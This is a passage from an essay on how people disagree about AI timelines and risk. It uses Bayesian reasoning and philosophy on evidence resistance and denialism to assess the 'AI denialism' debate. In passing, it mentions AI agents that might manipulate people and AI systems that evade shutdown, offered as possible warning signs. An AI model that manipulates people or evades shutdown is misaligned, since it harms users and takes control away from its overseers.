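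Ord agrees that governments and academics should hedge more against early arrival, and that safety work may be worth more now because fewer people are doing it. But he disagrees about how far specialists in AI risk should go, because he thinks they already hedge strongly and may be neglecting projects that need five years or more, such as founding a research field. On his forecast, a book that takes five years to have an effect has a one in five chance of coming too late, so it keeps about 80% of its expected value.

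The remaining argument for prioritizing the early scenario depends on how much more one can achieve in it. Forethought notes that later arrival leaves more time to train people, raise money and understand the problem. It also estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be 30 to 50% more valuable if fully automated AI research arrives by 2035 than if it arrives by 2027, mainly because an early arrival makes an extreme concentration of power more likely. At the top of that range, someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would have to cut it by more than 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to justify prioritizing the earlier one. If they also thought the 2035 scenario was twice as likely, they would need to cut it by more than three points.

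Forethought calls these estimates rough. It finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately should concentrate on early dates, while donors may do more good by preparing for dates around 2035. So two people with the same forecast could sensibly make different plans.

Belief and planning conflict only if someone lets the plan change the forecast. A researcher who has good reason to work as though AI will arrive in 2028 may start telling people that it will. Others who respect her judgement would then mistake that date for what she actually believes and move their own dates earlier, with no way of knowing that it partly reflects where she thinks her work matters most.

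## When doubt becomes resistance to evidence

Most of the disagreements about AI described so far can arise without anyone being stubborn or dishonest, because forecasters start from different precedents, trust different sources and expect different obstacles. But people do sometimes refuse evidence they ought to accept. Philosophers and health researchers have tried to define this failure, mostly with medicine and climate science in mind, and their definitions are narrower than the everyday use of "denier" as an insult.

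### Rejecting evidence with and without good reason

*Resistance to Evidence* (Simion 2024) describes a detective, Dave, who is a close friend of the butler. Dave finds the butler's bloody gloves, his fingerprints on the murder weapon and his written confession, but can't bring himself to believe that his friend did it. In another of Simion's examples, Mary's partner works late more and more often and comes home smelling of floral perfume, and Mary admires his taste in fragrance. Both Dave and Mary fail to take up excellent evidence that is easily available to them, which Simion calls evidence resistance.

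Other people reject good evidence for good reasons, which philosophers call defeaters. A defeater can be evidence against the claim or a reason to distrust the source. If a woman's neighbours have always been reliable and now tell her that vaccines are unsafe, she has some reason to be less confident in what the experts say, even though the neighbours are wrong. Simion also cites research on Black and Caribbean communities in Britain, where doubts about vaccines come largely from a distrust of the health service that is partly justified by past experience. She suspects that justified rejection is much more common than resistance.

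To show that someone is resisting evidence about AI, a critic has to show that the evidence was easily available and that the person had no good reason to discount it. People outside Anthropic and METR can't resist the redacted parts of METR's report, because they can't read them. A reader who discounts a company's own account of its progress may have good reason to distrust the source. But she can't defend herself by saying she never looked at public test results. Saint-Croix (2025), reviewing Simion's book *Resistance to Evidence*, explains that Simion rejects the assumption that a person's evidence is only what is already in her head.

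Simion's account is also stricter than Bayes' rule in that it requires good grounds for the prior. Suppose someone believes for no good reason that all vaccines are dangerous, and infers that a new one must be dangerous too. She has reasoned consistently from her prior, but Simion still counts her as resisting evidence. Carla, the hypothetical reader who moved from 1% to 4% after METR's report, moved as far as the evidence required, but on Simion's view we would still need to know whether she had good grounds for the 1%.

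If someone rejects evidence for good reasons, more evidence from sources they trust should persuade them, but it might do little for Dave, who already has a confession.

### Denialism needs something settled to deny

Denialism is a more serious charge, since it concerns how people argue as well as what they believe. *Denialism* (Diethelm and McKee, 2009) adopts Mark and Chris Hoofnagle's definition of it as the use of rhetoric to create the appearance of a legitimate debate where none exists. The paper lists five marks of denialism and says that denialists use some or all of them together. The first two columns of the table give the marks and their examples, and the last gives legitimate behaviour in the AI debate that looks similar.

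| Mark | Example | Legitimate behaviour that resembles it |
|---|---|---|
| Alleging a conspiracy | Treating peer review as a tool that conspirators use to suppress dissent | Pointing out that AI companies profit from impressive results |
| Fake experts | Philip Morris recruited scientists to counter the evidence on second-hand smoke | Citing a real expert who holds a minority view |
| Selectivity | Campaigners against vaccination rely on a study of 12 children, although 10 of its 13 authors retracted the suggested link with autism | Relying on one test because it most resembles real work |
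| Impossible expectations | Philip Morris promoted a standard under which a doubling of the odds of disease would be too weak to show a cause | Asking for a forecaster's record before relying on a forecast |
| Misrepresentation and fallacies | Pro-smoking groups compare tobacco control to Nazism because Hitler supported some anti-smoking campaigns | Misunderstanding which definition of AGI an opponent uses |

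The five marks alone don't establish denialism. All the cases that Diethelm and McKee discuss, such as the denial that HIV causes AIDS, involve rejecting an overwhelming scientific consensus about the evidence. No such consensus exists about when AGI will arrive or how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 may argue badly and even show all five marks, but they aren't denying a settled finding. The claim that AI models have become much better at competition mathematics since 2022 is a far better candidate for a settled finding.

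A person accused of denialism can therefore answer that there is no consensus, or that they have followed the ground rules of debate. For Diethelm and McKee, those rules include looking at the evidence as a whole and rejecting deliberate distortions. Reason's *If You Question the Deadliness of Secondhand Smoke* disputes their own list of examples on the first ground, objecting that they liken people who question the hazards of second-hand smoke to people who deny the Holocaust. The objection is reasonable, even if the evidence on second-hand smoke is strong. Using one label for such different cases doesn't show how strong the evidence is in each, and accusers can use the most notorious case to discredit people in the least certain one.

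The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson treats science denial as a form of pseudoscience. In *How connected are the major forms of irrationality?* (2018), he defines a pseudoscience as a doctrine on a scientific subject that is too unreliable to trust at all, but that its main proponents present as the most reliable information available. Unlike astrologers and homeopaths, who mainly want to promote a theory of their own, science deniers mainly want to discredit someone else's, usually by claiming that scientists are divided when they aren't. *Science Denialism Is a Form of Pseudoscience* (2021), a summary of Hansson's work, adds that they set "deviant" criteria, raising their standards until the other side can't meet them.

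Hansson's charge also requires more than error or even carelessness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008) compares a creationist who thinks humans lived alongside *Tyrannosaurus rex* with a palaeontologist who mistakes a dinosaur's thigh bone for a mammal's. The palaeontologist will discuss her colleagues' objections in detail and will probably change her mind if they are good enough, while the creationist will avoid them. The difference shows only when somebody objects, so we can't tell from one mistaken statement about AI which kind of person made it.

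A statement can also become indefensible over time. Newton's theory of gravity was excellent science in the nineteenth century, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it would be pseudoscientific to claim today that it is more than a very useful approximation. The superforecasters who gave AI almost no chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 made a bad forecast, but someone who says today that AI can't reach that standard is contradicting a result and needs to explain what was wrong with that result.

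Much of the AI debate lies outside established science, which limits how far Hansson's definition applies. But he thinks the same rules govern other ways of finding out facts, including criminal investigation and animal tracking. Hunters with strong reasons to expect an antelope to head for the waterhole have to change their minds if its tracks lead the other way. Likewise, people who hold a theory that language models can never do a certain kind of task have to give it up if the models start doing it.

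### How the same evidence can drive people apart

*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that two people can see the same evidence and end up further apart without either being biased. For example, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones, and both see that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she concludes that he is the stronger player, while Bob thinks Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is.

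Two people can disagree more after seeing one result in favor of each side. In one of Jern and colleagues' models, Alice is 80% confident that the death penalty deters crime, but thinks there is only a 20% chance that most experts believe it does. Bob gives these claims 20% and 80%. Both assume that a study has a 90% chance of finding the truth if the expert consensus is right, but only 50% if it is wrong, because researchers' biases then distort the results.

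They now read one study that finds a deterrent effect and one that finds none. If the consensus is right, the probability of two results in that order is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, whichever view the consensus supports. If the consensus is wrong, the probability is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The conflict between the studies is therefore evidence that the experts are mistaken. Alice thinks the experts disagree with her, so evidence that they are mistaken supports her view, and by Bayes' rule she goes from 80% to 88%. Bob also thinks the experts disagree with him, and he goes from 20% to 12%.

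This can happen only when something other than the disputed claim affects what the evidence will look like, as the experts' bias does here. If nothing else did, and Alice and Bob agreed on how likely each result was if the claim was true and if it was false, their beliefs would have to move in the same direction. Jern and colleagues simulated the three arrangements that allow divergence, using randomly chosen probabilities, and found divergence in roughly 5 to 12% of trials. *Rational Irrationality*, by Cook and Lewandowsky, applies the same kind of model to beliefs about climate change.

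Suppose an AI company delays a new model and cites safety. One person trusts the company and concludes that the model must be very capable. Another thinks companies use safety as an excuse for disappointing products and concludes that progress has slowed. Both could be reasoning well. They disagree about how candid the company is, and they could investigate that without agreeing about AGI.

### What happened in the death penalty experiment

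The death penalty example comes from *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979). The experiment recruited 48 students, some in favour of capital punishment and some against, and showed them two purported studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other finding that it doesn't. Each group thought the study on its own side was better conducted and more convincing, which psychologists call biased assimilation. The students also reported that the mixed evidence had strengthened their existing opinions.

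The model of Alice and Bob provides an innocent explanation of this result. Jern and colleagues claim only that the experiment can't rule this explanation out, not that it is correct.

Biased assimilation has replicated much better than polarization. In *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon* (1993), Miller, McHoskey and colleagues found substantial biased assimilation in four studies. They also found polarization on capital punishment, but only in people's own reports of how their attitudes had changed, which can be wrong. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996), Kuhn and Lao concluded that genuine polarization happens, but infrequently. They distinguished it from cases where people who start out neutral adopt a moderate position.

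The original design also had no comparison group, since every student saw both studies. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, ran three large survey experiments, one of which used updated versions of the 1979 materials. When they analysed the 118 people who saw one study on each side in the way the original researchers had, they got very similar results. But when they compared people who had received different evidence at random, supporters and opponents of capital punishment both moved in the direction of the evidence. In none of the three experiments did unwelcome information push people the other way. (A later list of eight corrections, *Errata*, leaves this conclusion unchanged.)

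A person who complains about the methods of every unwelcome study may still learn from it. Anyone judging whether a sceptic or an enthusiast is resisting evidence about AI should look at how that person's forecast changed, not just at how harshly they reviewed the study.

### Today's credence and tomorrow's

Bayes' rule provides a stricter test, one that a person can apply before any evidence arrives. Suppose exactly one of several results, E₁ to Eₙ, will occur. If a claim H is true, it will be true along with one of those results, so

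P(H) = P(H and E₁) + … + P(H and Eₙ)

By the definition of conditional probability, this equals

P(H) = P(E₁) × P(H | E₁) + … + P(Eₙ) × P(H | Eₙ)

Each P(H | E) is the credence the person should hold after seeing that result. The formula therefore proves that a person's credence today must equal the weighted average of the credences they expect to hold later. Ana satisfied this rule after METR's report.

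Suppose someone is 60% confident that AI progress will stall. The next model will be either weak or strong, and she thinks the two are equally likely. If a weak model would raise her confidence to 75%, then a strong one must lower it to x, where

0.60 = 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × x

so x is 45%. If she says that a weak model would show that progress is stalling but a strong one would show nothing, she expects an average of 67.5%, and has no good reason to be at 60% now.

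The required changes need not be equal. If she had thought a weak model 80% likely, and would raise her probability of a stall from 60% to 75% after seeing one, she would have to lower it to zero after a strong model, because 0.8 × 0.75 is already 0.60. People who treat every disappointing release as a sign of a stall rarely accept that a strong release should change their minds that much. The same arithmetic applies to an enthusiast who counts a strong model as proof that AGI is near and explains a weak one by saying that the company is hiding something better.

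The test works best when people write down their answers in advance. Once a strong model has appeared, anyone can claim to have thought it very likely, in which case it should have changed their view little. The test also detects inconsistency but not bad priors, so Simion's unreasonable but consistent vaccine sceptic would pass it.

Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* (2023) that the rule has exceptions when evidence is ambiguous. In his example, you see a word with missing letters and have to judge whether any real word fits. If you find one, you know the answer is yes, but if you don't, you can't tell whether no word fits or you missed it, so Dorst thinks you should stay close to your original 50%. Your confidence can go up a lot or down a little, so on average you can expect it to go up.

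The usual reply would be that you can allow for how good you are at finding words. Suppose a word exists half the time and you find half of the words that exist, so you succeed a quarter of the time. If you fail, your confidence that there is a word should fall to 0.25/0.75, or 33%, which keeps your average confidence across success and failure at 50%. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* defends the standard rule that this average should match your starting confidence, under the name "conservation of expected evidence". Dorst answers that people can reasonably be unsure how to read their own failure. If your confidence fell only to 45% when you failed, the average would be about 59%.

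Dorst's argument is a warning about AI even if the standard rule survives. Looking for a flaw in a benchmark result is like looking for a missing word. Finding one is clear evidence, but finding none may only mean that you didn't look hard enough. A sceptic who spends years looking for flaws in impressive results could therefore become steadily more sceptical even if every search was sensible, and an enthusiast who looks for flaws in failed tests could drift the other way. Dorst points out that the cases in Jern's paper are different because neither person can predict which way their beliefs will move. Anyone who can predict their own drift has a reason to let an opponent choose some of the results they examine.

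### Questions to ask of either side

These theories suggest questions that a reader can ask without first settling the dispute about AI. The easiest is whether the person denies an observation or only a projection. METR has measured longer time horizons for newer models, so someone who says that horizons have not grown on METR's tasks has to explain what is wrong with the measurements. Someone who accepts the measurements but expects growth to slow has not denied any observation. Enthusiasts can also confuse projections with observations, by treating an extrapolated trend as if it had already been measured and demanding that others accept evidence that doesn't exist yet.

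A person should also be able to name a result that would change their mind. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific claim must be capable of conflicting with some conceivable observation. Critics replied that most pseudosciences pass this test easily. Astrology, for example, makes claims that people have checked and found false. Popper answered that a doctrine loses its scientific status when its promoters refuse to accept falsification, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. So whether a forecaster changes their mind when the result comes matters more than whether they can name it beforehand. The result should also be able to arrive in time to be useful. A sceptic who would be convinced only by a catastrophe, or a worried person who would be reassured only by a century of safety, has named a result that can't help anyone decide what to do now.

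It is harder to judge whether people hold welcome and unwelcome evidence to the same standard, because it is often reasonable to be more suspicious of surprising results. If a thermometer reads −40 °C in July, it makes sense to check the thermometer. But checking only the results you dislike can bias your conclusion even if all your criticisms are correct. Suppose a forecaster has ten independent results of equal strength, five on each side, and two on each side have a hidden flaw. She examines the five unwelcome results and correctly throws out two, but keeps all five welcome ones. If each result has a likelihood ratio of 2 in its own direction, the two extra welcome results multiply her odds in favor of the welcome conclusion by 2 × 2 = 4, even though the evidence was balanced.

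One remedy is to imagine the same study with the opposite result. A sceptic who dismisses surveys of AI company staff when the staff report large gains shouldn't cite such a survey when they report small ones, unless it was better designed. Someone who trusts a company's figures for revenue and research speed should also trust its figures for how often its agents fail.

Everyone in this dispute has made failed predictions, so it also matters how they responded. The philosopher Imre Lakatos judged whole research programmes, meaning the series of theories a group of researchers puts forward over time. He called a programme progressive if its new theories make surprising predictions that come true, and degenerating if researchers devise each theory only to fit facts they already know.

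Suppose a sceptic predicted that language models would never solve competition problems in mathematics. When they do, he says that they memorized the answers from their training data. If he is right, the models should do much worse on problems written after their training ended. If they do, that result supports his explanation. If they do just as well and he says the new problems must resemble old ones, we should ask him what would count as different enough. If he only ever answers after seeing the scores, he can explain any result without having predicted it.

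An enthusiast whose prediction of mass automation fails may say that companies are slow to adopt new tools. This too can be a good explanation, since it predicts that the firms that adopted AI earliest and most fully already show large gains. It stops being a good explanation if those firms show no gains and he finds a new reason for each one.

Lakatos's standard can be harsh, because he would call a programme that makes no progress pseudoscientific even if its members worked hard to improve it. The philosopher Paul Thagard once proposed that a field also had to neglect its problems and select its evidence before it counted as pseudoscience, though he later replaced this with a longer set of criteria. Thagard's early version seems fairer for AI forecasts, because people have only recently begun to score them in any number and a few poor years could be bad luck. Forecasters who refused to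 examine those years couldn't blame luck for the refusal.

### Moved goalposts

People often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts, which means setting a test for AI and then demanding a harder one when AI passes. The accusation is sometimes right, but a sceptic can also learn from the pass that the test was a poor measure. She can then use Bayes' rule to work out how much of her earlier claim about what a pass would show she may withdraw.

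Suppose Fay gives a 10% chance that a new machine has general intelligence and has chosen a test that she thinks is 80% likely to be a good one. A generally intelligent machine would pass with 90% probability. A machine without general intelligence would pass a good test 1% of the time and a poor test 50% of the time. The machine passes. The possible explanations had these probabilities beforehand:

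- it is generally intelligent and passed: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09
- it isn't, and the test is poor: 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.09
- it isn't, and it passed a good test by luck: 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.01 ≈ 0.007

Dividing each by the total of about 0.187 gives 48%, 48% and 4%. Fay is right to doubt her test much more than before, but she must also raise her credence in general intelligence from 10% to 48%. If she says "it was a bad test" and stays at 10%, she is accepting only the part of the update that suits her.

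She could legitimately return to her old opinion. Suppose the machine then fails at an ordinary job that 90% of machines without general intelligence would fail at, but only 10% of those with it would. Her odds fall to a ninth of what they were, and her credence drops to about 9%. To an outsider, it might look as if nothing could change her mind, although she has twice changed it a lot for good reasons.

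Timing is usually the best evidence about motives. A critic who said before any model passed a test that it rewarded memorization has a much stronger case than one who noticed only afterwards. The complaint is also more credible if it would apply to a model that failed. A test that is too narrow to show that a model is intelligent may also be too narrow to show that one isn't, so a critic who makes this complaint should withdraw any argument based on earlier failures on the test.

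Researchers who replace a test can help readers recognize honest reasons for the change by publishing results on both versions, as METR did when it changed its tasks in January. Forecasters who expect fast progress can also change their criteria after the fact. The AI Futures Project's second grading of *AI 2027* left out a disappointing benchmark score along with other older predictions, but the project disclosed the omission, so readers can account for it.

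### Can dissent do harm?

Even honest doubt takes up other people's time, and organized doubt can do more damage. In a 2015 paper on climate scepticism, the philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner argued that dissent can hold back knowledge as well as delay policy. Attacks forced climate scientists to spend time replying, and could make some afraid to study certain topics or to state their conclusions as firmly as the evidence allowed.

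Biddle and Leuschner proposed that dissent from a claim is harmful in this way when four conditions all hold. Wrongly rejecting the claim would probably have severe consequences, and the dissenting research violates established standards. The researchers also try hard to avoid errors that would cost producers money, and as a result make more errors that would endanger the public. Finally, these two risks fall largely on different people. Industry-funded tobacco research fits well, since a false alarm would have reduced the companies' sales, while false reassurance led to smokers' deaths.

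Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann argue in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) that criteria like these are unreliable and can silence useful dissent. Scientists often disagree about the proper standards, and a critic who questions a field's standards may look just like one who breaks them. People also disagree about which risks are acceptable. If a field's leading members decide who counts as a harmful dissenter, they could dismiss a critic who has found a real mistake and discourage others from speaking up.

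Their objection is especially strong for AI forecasts. A company that plays down the dangers of its product fits part of Biddle and Leuschner's description, because a false alarm would hurt the company while false reassurance would hurt the public. But their description also requires that the dissent break the field's established standards, and AI forecasting has hardly any. A false alarm can hurt the public too, for instance if it leads to an unnecessary ban that delays a medical treatment. Anyone writing a rule against harmful dissent would have to decide in advance which mistake is worse, and that is a large part of what people disagree about.

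Diethelm and McKee think denialists should be allowed a voice, but recommend exposing their tactics in public instead of debating the subject with them. That may be good advice about the tobacco industry, but it is risky where the question is still open, because the same argument can contain both a denialist tactic and a valid objection. The philosopher Tom Settle argued that science depends more on the critical attitude built into its institutions than on the virtues of individual scientists. A stubborn critic who would never change his own forecast may still find a real flaw in a benchmark, and other researchers can check his claim and use it whatever his motives are.

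## The charge of AI denialism and the replies to it

People compared AI sceptics with science sceptics before ChatGPT existed. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy classified the reasons people give for not worrying about AI, drew parallels with scepticism about other scientific subjects, and suggested ways to make AI researchers less sceptical. The sceptics he described could agree with him about everything AI could do at the time and still think a catastrophe unlikely.

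The comparison with science denial is hard to defend, because there is no scientific consensus on the size of the risk.

Later accusers have mostly criticized people who doubt what AI can do. Mowshowitz, in *The Three AI Pills*, sorts people by whether they accept that AI can do what it already does, that it will be able to do a lot more, and that it will do nearly everything better than people within our lifetimes. He thinks it is unreasonable to reject either of the first two claims but reasonable to doubt the third. He also says that sincere disagreements about AI are usually about future capabilities. That doesn't fit the adversarial collaboration, where both sides expected similarly capable AI by 2100 but disagreed about the danger. Someone could accept all three of Mowshowitz's claims and still count as a sceptic for Yampolskiy.

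### Rosenberg and the stages of grief

Louis Rosenberg, the head of the AI company Unanimous AI, wrote *The rise of AI denialism* for Big Think after Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. He complains that pundits call AI's output "slop", claim that progress has hit a wall and dismiss the boom as a bubble. He explains this as denial, the first stage of grief, and says the public can't face the prospect of machines outthinking them.

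Rosenberg uses "denial" for doubts about a present capability, a future capability and a risk. His claim that AI was still improving is well supported, since anyone could check it. He also predicts that AI will rival human creativity and read people's emotions better than any person can, and he warns that AI agents could use this skill to manipulate us. Someone who doubts those forecasts hasn't rejected any observation. Rosenberg is right that "there is no proof that AI will not surpass us", but there was also no proof that it would.

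Some of the people Rosenberg criticizes may not disagree with him about capability. A technology can improve quickly while investors overpay for the companies that make it, so someone can call the boom a bubble without denying progress. Rosenberg treats the huge sums invested as a sign of how important AI will become, but investors also spend huge sums during bubbles.

One of Rosenberg's examples doesn't establish that forecasters were too pessimistic. In a survey from 2019 and 2020, computer scientists gave a 75% chance that by 2033 AI would write clean code for simple algorithms such as Quicksort, a standard way to sort a list. AI reached this point many years sooner. But a 75% chance by 2033 includes the chance that it happens in 2022, so the early success doesn't contradict the forecast, which has a good Brier score of 0.06. To show pessimism, Rosenberg would need the probabilities the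 scientists gave for earlier dates.

In a later VentureBeat article, *AI denial is becoming an enterprise risk*, Rosenberg calls denial "a reasonable reaction" to a disturbing prospect. He means that it is understandable, but he still diagnoses people when he could have answered their arguments.

### Mounk's three genres

In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk finds three kinds of denialism in the press: claims that AI is incompetent, that it is a "stochastic parrot" (a machine that only repeats likely sequences of words), and that its economic impact is overstated.

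Articles that call AI incompetent deny a present capability, and Mounk is right that much of this writing was plainly wrong when he wrote. His most extreme example is the New Yorker writer Jia Tolentino, who admitted that she had never used ChatGPT. If she had made claims about what it can't do, she would come close to Simion's idea of evidence resistance, because the evidence was so easy to get. But most of her complaints that Mounk quotes are about harm, such as hidden bias and lonelier users, and she could be right about those without having used ChatGPT.

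Mounk overstates his own case too. He writes that today's chatbots "vastly outperform" Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Specialized chess programs do, but general chatbots were still making illegal moves in 2025.

"Stochastic parrot" is a claim about how AI works. Mounk answers that if a chatbot does in seconds what took skilled people weeks, it will change the world regardless of how it works. This is a good answer to anyone who uses the phrase to dismiss results. But the phrase can also be part of a prediction. A programmer who commented on Mounk's essay argued that because models are parrots, developers can make them honest only by patching one subject at a time, which won't scale. This prediction may be wrong, but it can be tested against new models.

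The denialism label fits the economic dispute least well. Mounk concedes that large productivity gains and widespread disruption of office work had not yet appeared, so an article reporting their absence was accurate. The economists he criticizes also forecast that AI, like earlier technologies, will create new jobs to replace the ones it destroys. Mounk doubts this because no earlier machine outdid most people at most tasks, but he calls the matter "at best an open question", so the economists are not denying an established fact.

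### The replies

In Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*, Richard Stevens, a lawyer, objects to the diagnosis. He points out that Rosenberg shifts from denialism, the rejection of established facts, to denial, a common way of coping with bad news. Evidence that people are frightened doesn't show that they are wrong. Stevens also notes that Rosenberg names none of the people he calls deniers, so readers can't check whether they hold the views he attributes to them. Stevens calls the label "poisoning the well", meaning that it turns readers against critics before they have heard them.

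His examples of denialism include the claims that AI doesn't exist, that nobody uses language models and that AI systems never improve. The list is sensible but short, since someone who admits that AI exists and sometimes improves could still reject many well-established results.

In *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, the computational linguist Emily Bender (2026) objects instead that the label "denialism" dismisses people who reject the whole project of "AI", a term she puts in quotation marks because she doubts that it names one coherent thing. She argues that activists who fight data centres and artists who accuse AI companies of stealing their work understand what is happening and want to stop it. She also rejects the claim that the technology is inevitable.

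Bender is right that opposing AI isn't the same as denying what it can do. Someone can accept a model's benchmark scores and still think the company shouldn't have built it. What Rosenberg asks people to accept as inevitable also depends partly on choice, since governments could restrict AI or fund it.

Bender's reply doesn't protect factual claims in the same way. The business professor Ethan Mollick asked critics to design the hardest possible tests of what AI can do, and Bender declined because she doesn't work for AI companies. She has no duty to do their testing, but if a critic claims that the systems can't do some task and other people's tests show that they can, refusing to take part in the tests doesn't defend the claim. Bender also groups together several premises that she rejects, including that AI is a real thing, that it is inevitable and that it will bring unlimited productivity.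 A reader could reject the last two and still accept every result METR has published.

### The same charge in reverse

Sceptics also accuse their opponents of believing without evidence. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, compares attending a conference on the dangers of AGI to attending a service for someone else's faith.

The complaint includes specific objections to how forecasts are made. A scenario like *AI 2027* is persuasive partly because each event seems to follow from the last, but a good writer could make a different ending seem just as natural. Forecasters also build models for one particular argument and choose inputs that no earlier forecast has tested. They sometimes use evidence about one thing as evidence about another, as when they infer progress in every profession from progress in programming.

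These are weaknesses, and Lifland conceded some of them in his reply to titotal. But some critics also demand replicated studies before they will take a forecast seriously. Nobody can replicate an event that hasn't happened yet, and no replicated study shows that AGI is decades away. If only one side has to meet this standard, it is an example of what Diethelm and McKee call impossible expectations.

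A better objection is that nobody can refute forecasts of catastrophe. According to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next decade above 10%. Suppose his estimate is exactly 10%, a sceptic's is 0.1%, and a reader thinks each equally likely to be right. If humanity survives the decade, the reader should favour the sceptic by only 0.999/0.9, or about 1.1 to 1, which lowers her confidence in Hubinger's figure from 50% to 47%.

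So a decade of survival would hardly count against him. This is true of any small probability and doesn't mean that he has cheated. Insurers can't refute a 10% chance of fire with one house that didn't burn down, but they can check thousands of other houses, whereas he has only one planet to observe. He can make his estimate testable only by saying what he expects to see before a catastrophe, such as AI systems that evade shutdown. A sceptic who gives 0.1% has the same problem, because ten safe years wouldn't confirm that figure.

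### "Proven wrong" in 2025

In August 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces his full post. He said the doomers had predicted that the leading model would improve itself and leave its competitors far behind. He argued that the best models instead had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and each model was developing its own strengths. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported that the fear of a single dominant model now looked far-fetched.

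Another White House official, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI harmful and "now effectively proven wrong". In *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress*, Mowshowitz objects that officials, when pressed, often turn out to mean a very short period by "imminent", yet they still make policy as if AGI were decades away.

Sacks was right that rival models had similar scores in August 2025, but this couldn't refute *AI 2027*, the best-known forecast of this kind. The scenario placed its explosive progress in 2027, so similar scores in August 2025 were about as likely if it was right as if it was wrong.

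AGI's absence was also weak evidence. Suppose a forecaster had given AGI a 4% chance of arriving by August 2025 and a 40% chance by the end of 2027. When August passes without it, she should lower the second figure to (0.40 − 0.04)/(1 − 0.04), or 37.5%. Krishnan would have needed much stronger evidence to say the forecast had been proven wrong.

Sacks was more careful than his opening line suggests, writing that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change". His point about competition has held up fairly well. Tadepalli notes that Google's models had caught up with the leaders on public benchmarks by November 2026.

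The administration's policy changed much more than the rankings did. On the first day of his second term, Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring companies to test models and share the results with the government. But according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, Anthropic's Mythos model was so good at finding ways to attack computer systems that officials came to see it as a risk to national security. They opposed Anthropic's plan to let about 120 companies use it instead of 50, and discussed having the government review new models before release. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models. By then Sacks had left his post for a role on a council of science advisers.

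On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order's text, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, applies the new name to the same systems that existing law calls artificial intelligence. The newspaper says the change was meant to improve AI's poor public image. The new name doesn't make any system more capable, so it doesn't show that forecasts of superintelligence by 2026 were right.

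The episode shows why it was a mistake to treat safety concerns as refuted because one forecast of AGI looked too early. None of this proves that AGI is near. Officials changed their minds about a present danger in cybersecurity, and a person could share their alarm about Mythos while expecting AGI in 2060.

### Responsible scepticism

The philosopher Dan Williams described a kind of scepticism that is much harder to call denial in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (22 November 2026). He argues against what he calls the superintelligence perspective, the view that AI will automate most AI research within a few years, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and that those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards.

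In his account, a responsible sceptic accepts what researchers have measured. She doesn't dismiss AI as fancy autocomplete, deny abilities it already has, or confidently predict that progress is about to hit a wall. She also doesn't assume that human abilities depend on something mysterious that no machine could copy.

Williams sets out the evidence against his own side at length, including METR's time horizons and its report on Anthropic. He also reports that, in the week he wrote, a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. According to Williams, the mathematician found the proof with Claude's help, and others have independently verified it.

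He disputes the speed and scale. He suggests that automated research may accelerate less than people expect, that superintelligence may be more uneven and less powerful, and that society may change more gradually. He starts from a low prior because the superintelligence perspective predicts the largest and fastest transformation in human history within a few years, and extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.

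By Bayes' rule, someone who starts at 1% needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 99 to reach 50%. That is a lot, but two independent results with ratios of 10 each would be enough. A sceptic who keeps saying "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" should therefore be able to say how much the existing evidence has changed her estimate. She should also remember that a similar instinct led superforecasters to badly underestimate AI progress on Olympiad mathematics.

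Williams concedes that he knows of no conclusive argument for his view. He thinks sceptics must accept that the superintelligence perspective might be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. He adds that the strongest sceptical arguments don't dispute the direction AI is heading.

That second concession is of limited use because it gives no date. "AI will eventually do most research" could come true in 2028 or 2080, and a government would prepare very differently for each. A forecast that gets the direction right but is off by fifty years is still a bad forecast. The two sides have mostly been arguing about speed, so Williams has conceded less than his title suggests.

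Williams counts the psychologist Steven Pinker among the responsible sceptics. But Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, says that since 2019 Pinker has seemed to doubt, at each generation of GPT models, that AI would get more intelligent. If that is accurate, Pinker has made a string of failed predictions and should explain what he has learned from them.

Pinker also makes an argument that doesn't depend on those predictions. He thinks people wrongly treat intelligence as one quantity that can grow without limit. In his view, any system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent still, and that at some point AI will pass us. This refutes the claim that comparing intelligence is meaningless.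 It doesn't settle how soon AI will pass us or how powerful it will then be, or even whether it will pass us, since a quantity can keep rising without ever reaching a given level. Pinker's point about experiments could still be a reason to expect slower change, much like the claim that AI must learn from real-world use.

### Two claims under the same tests

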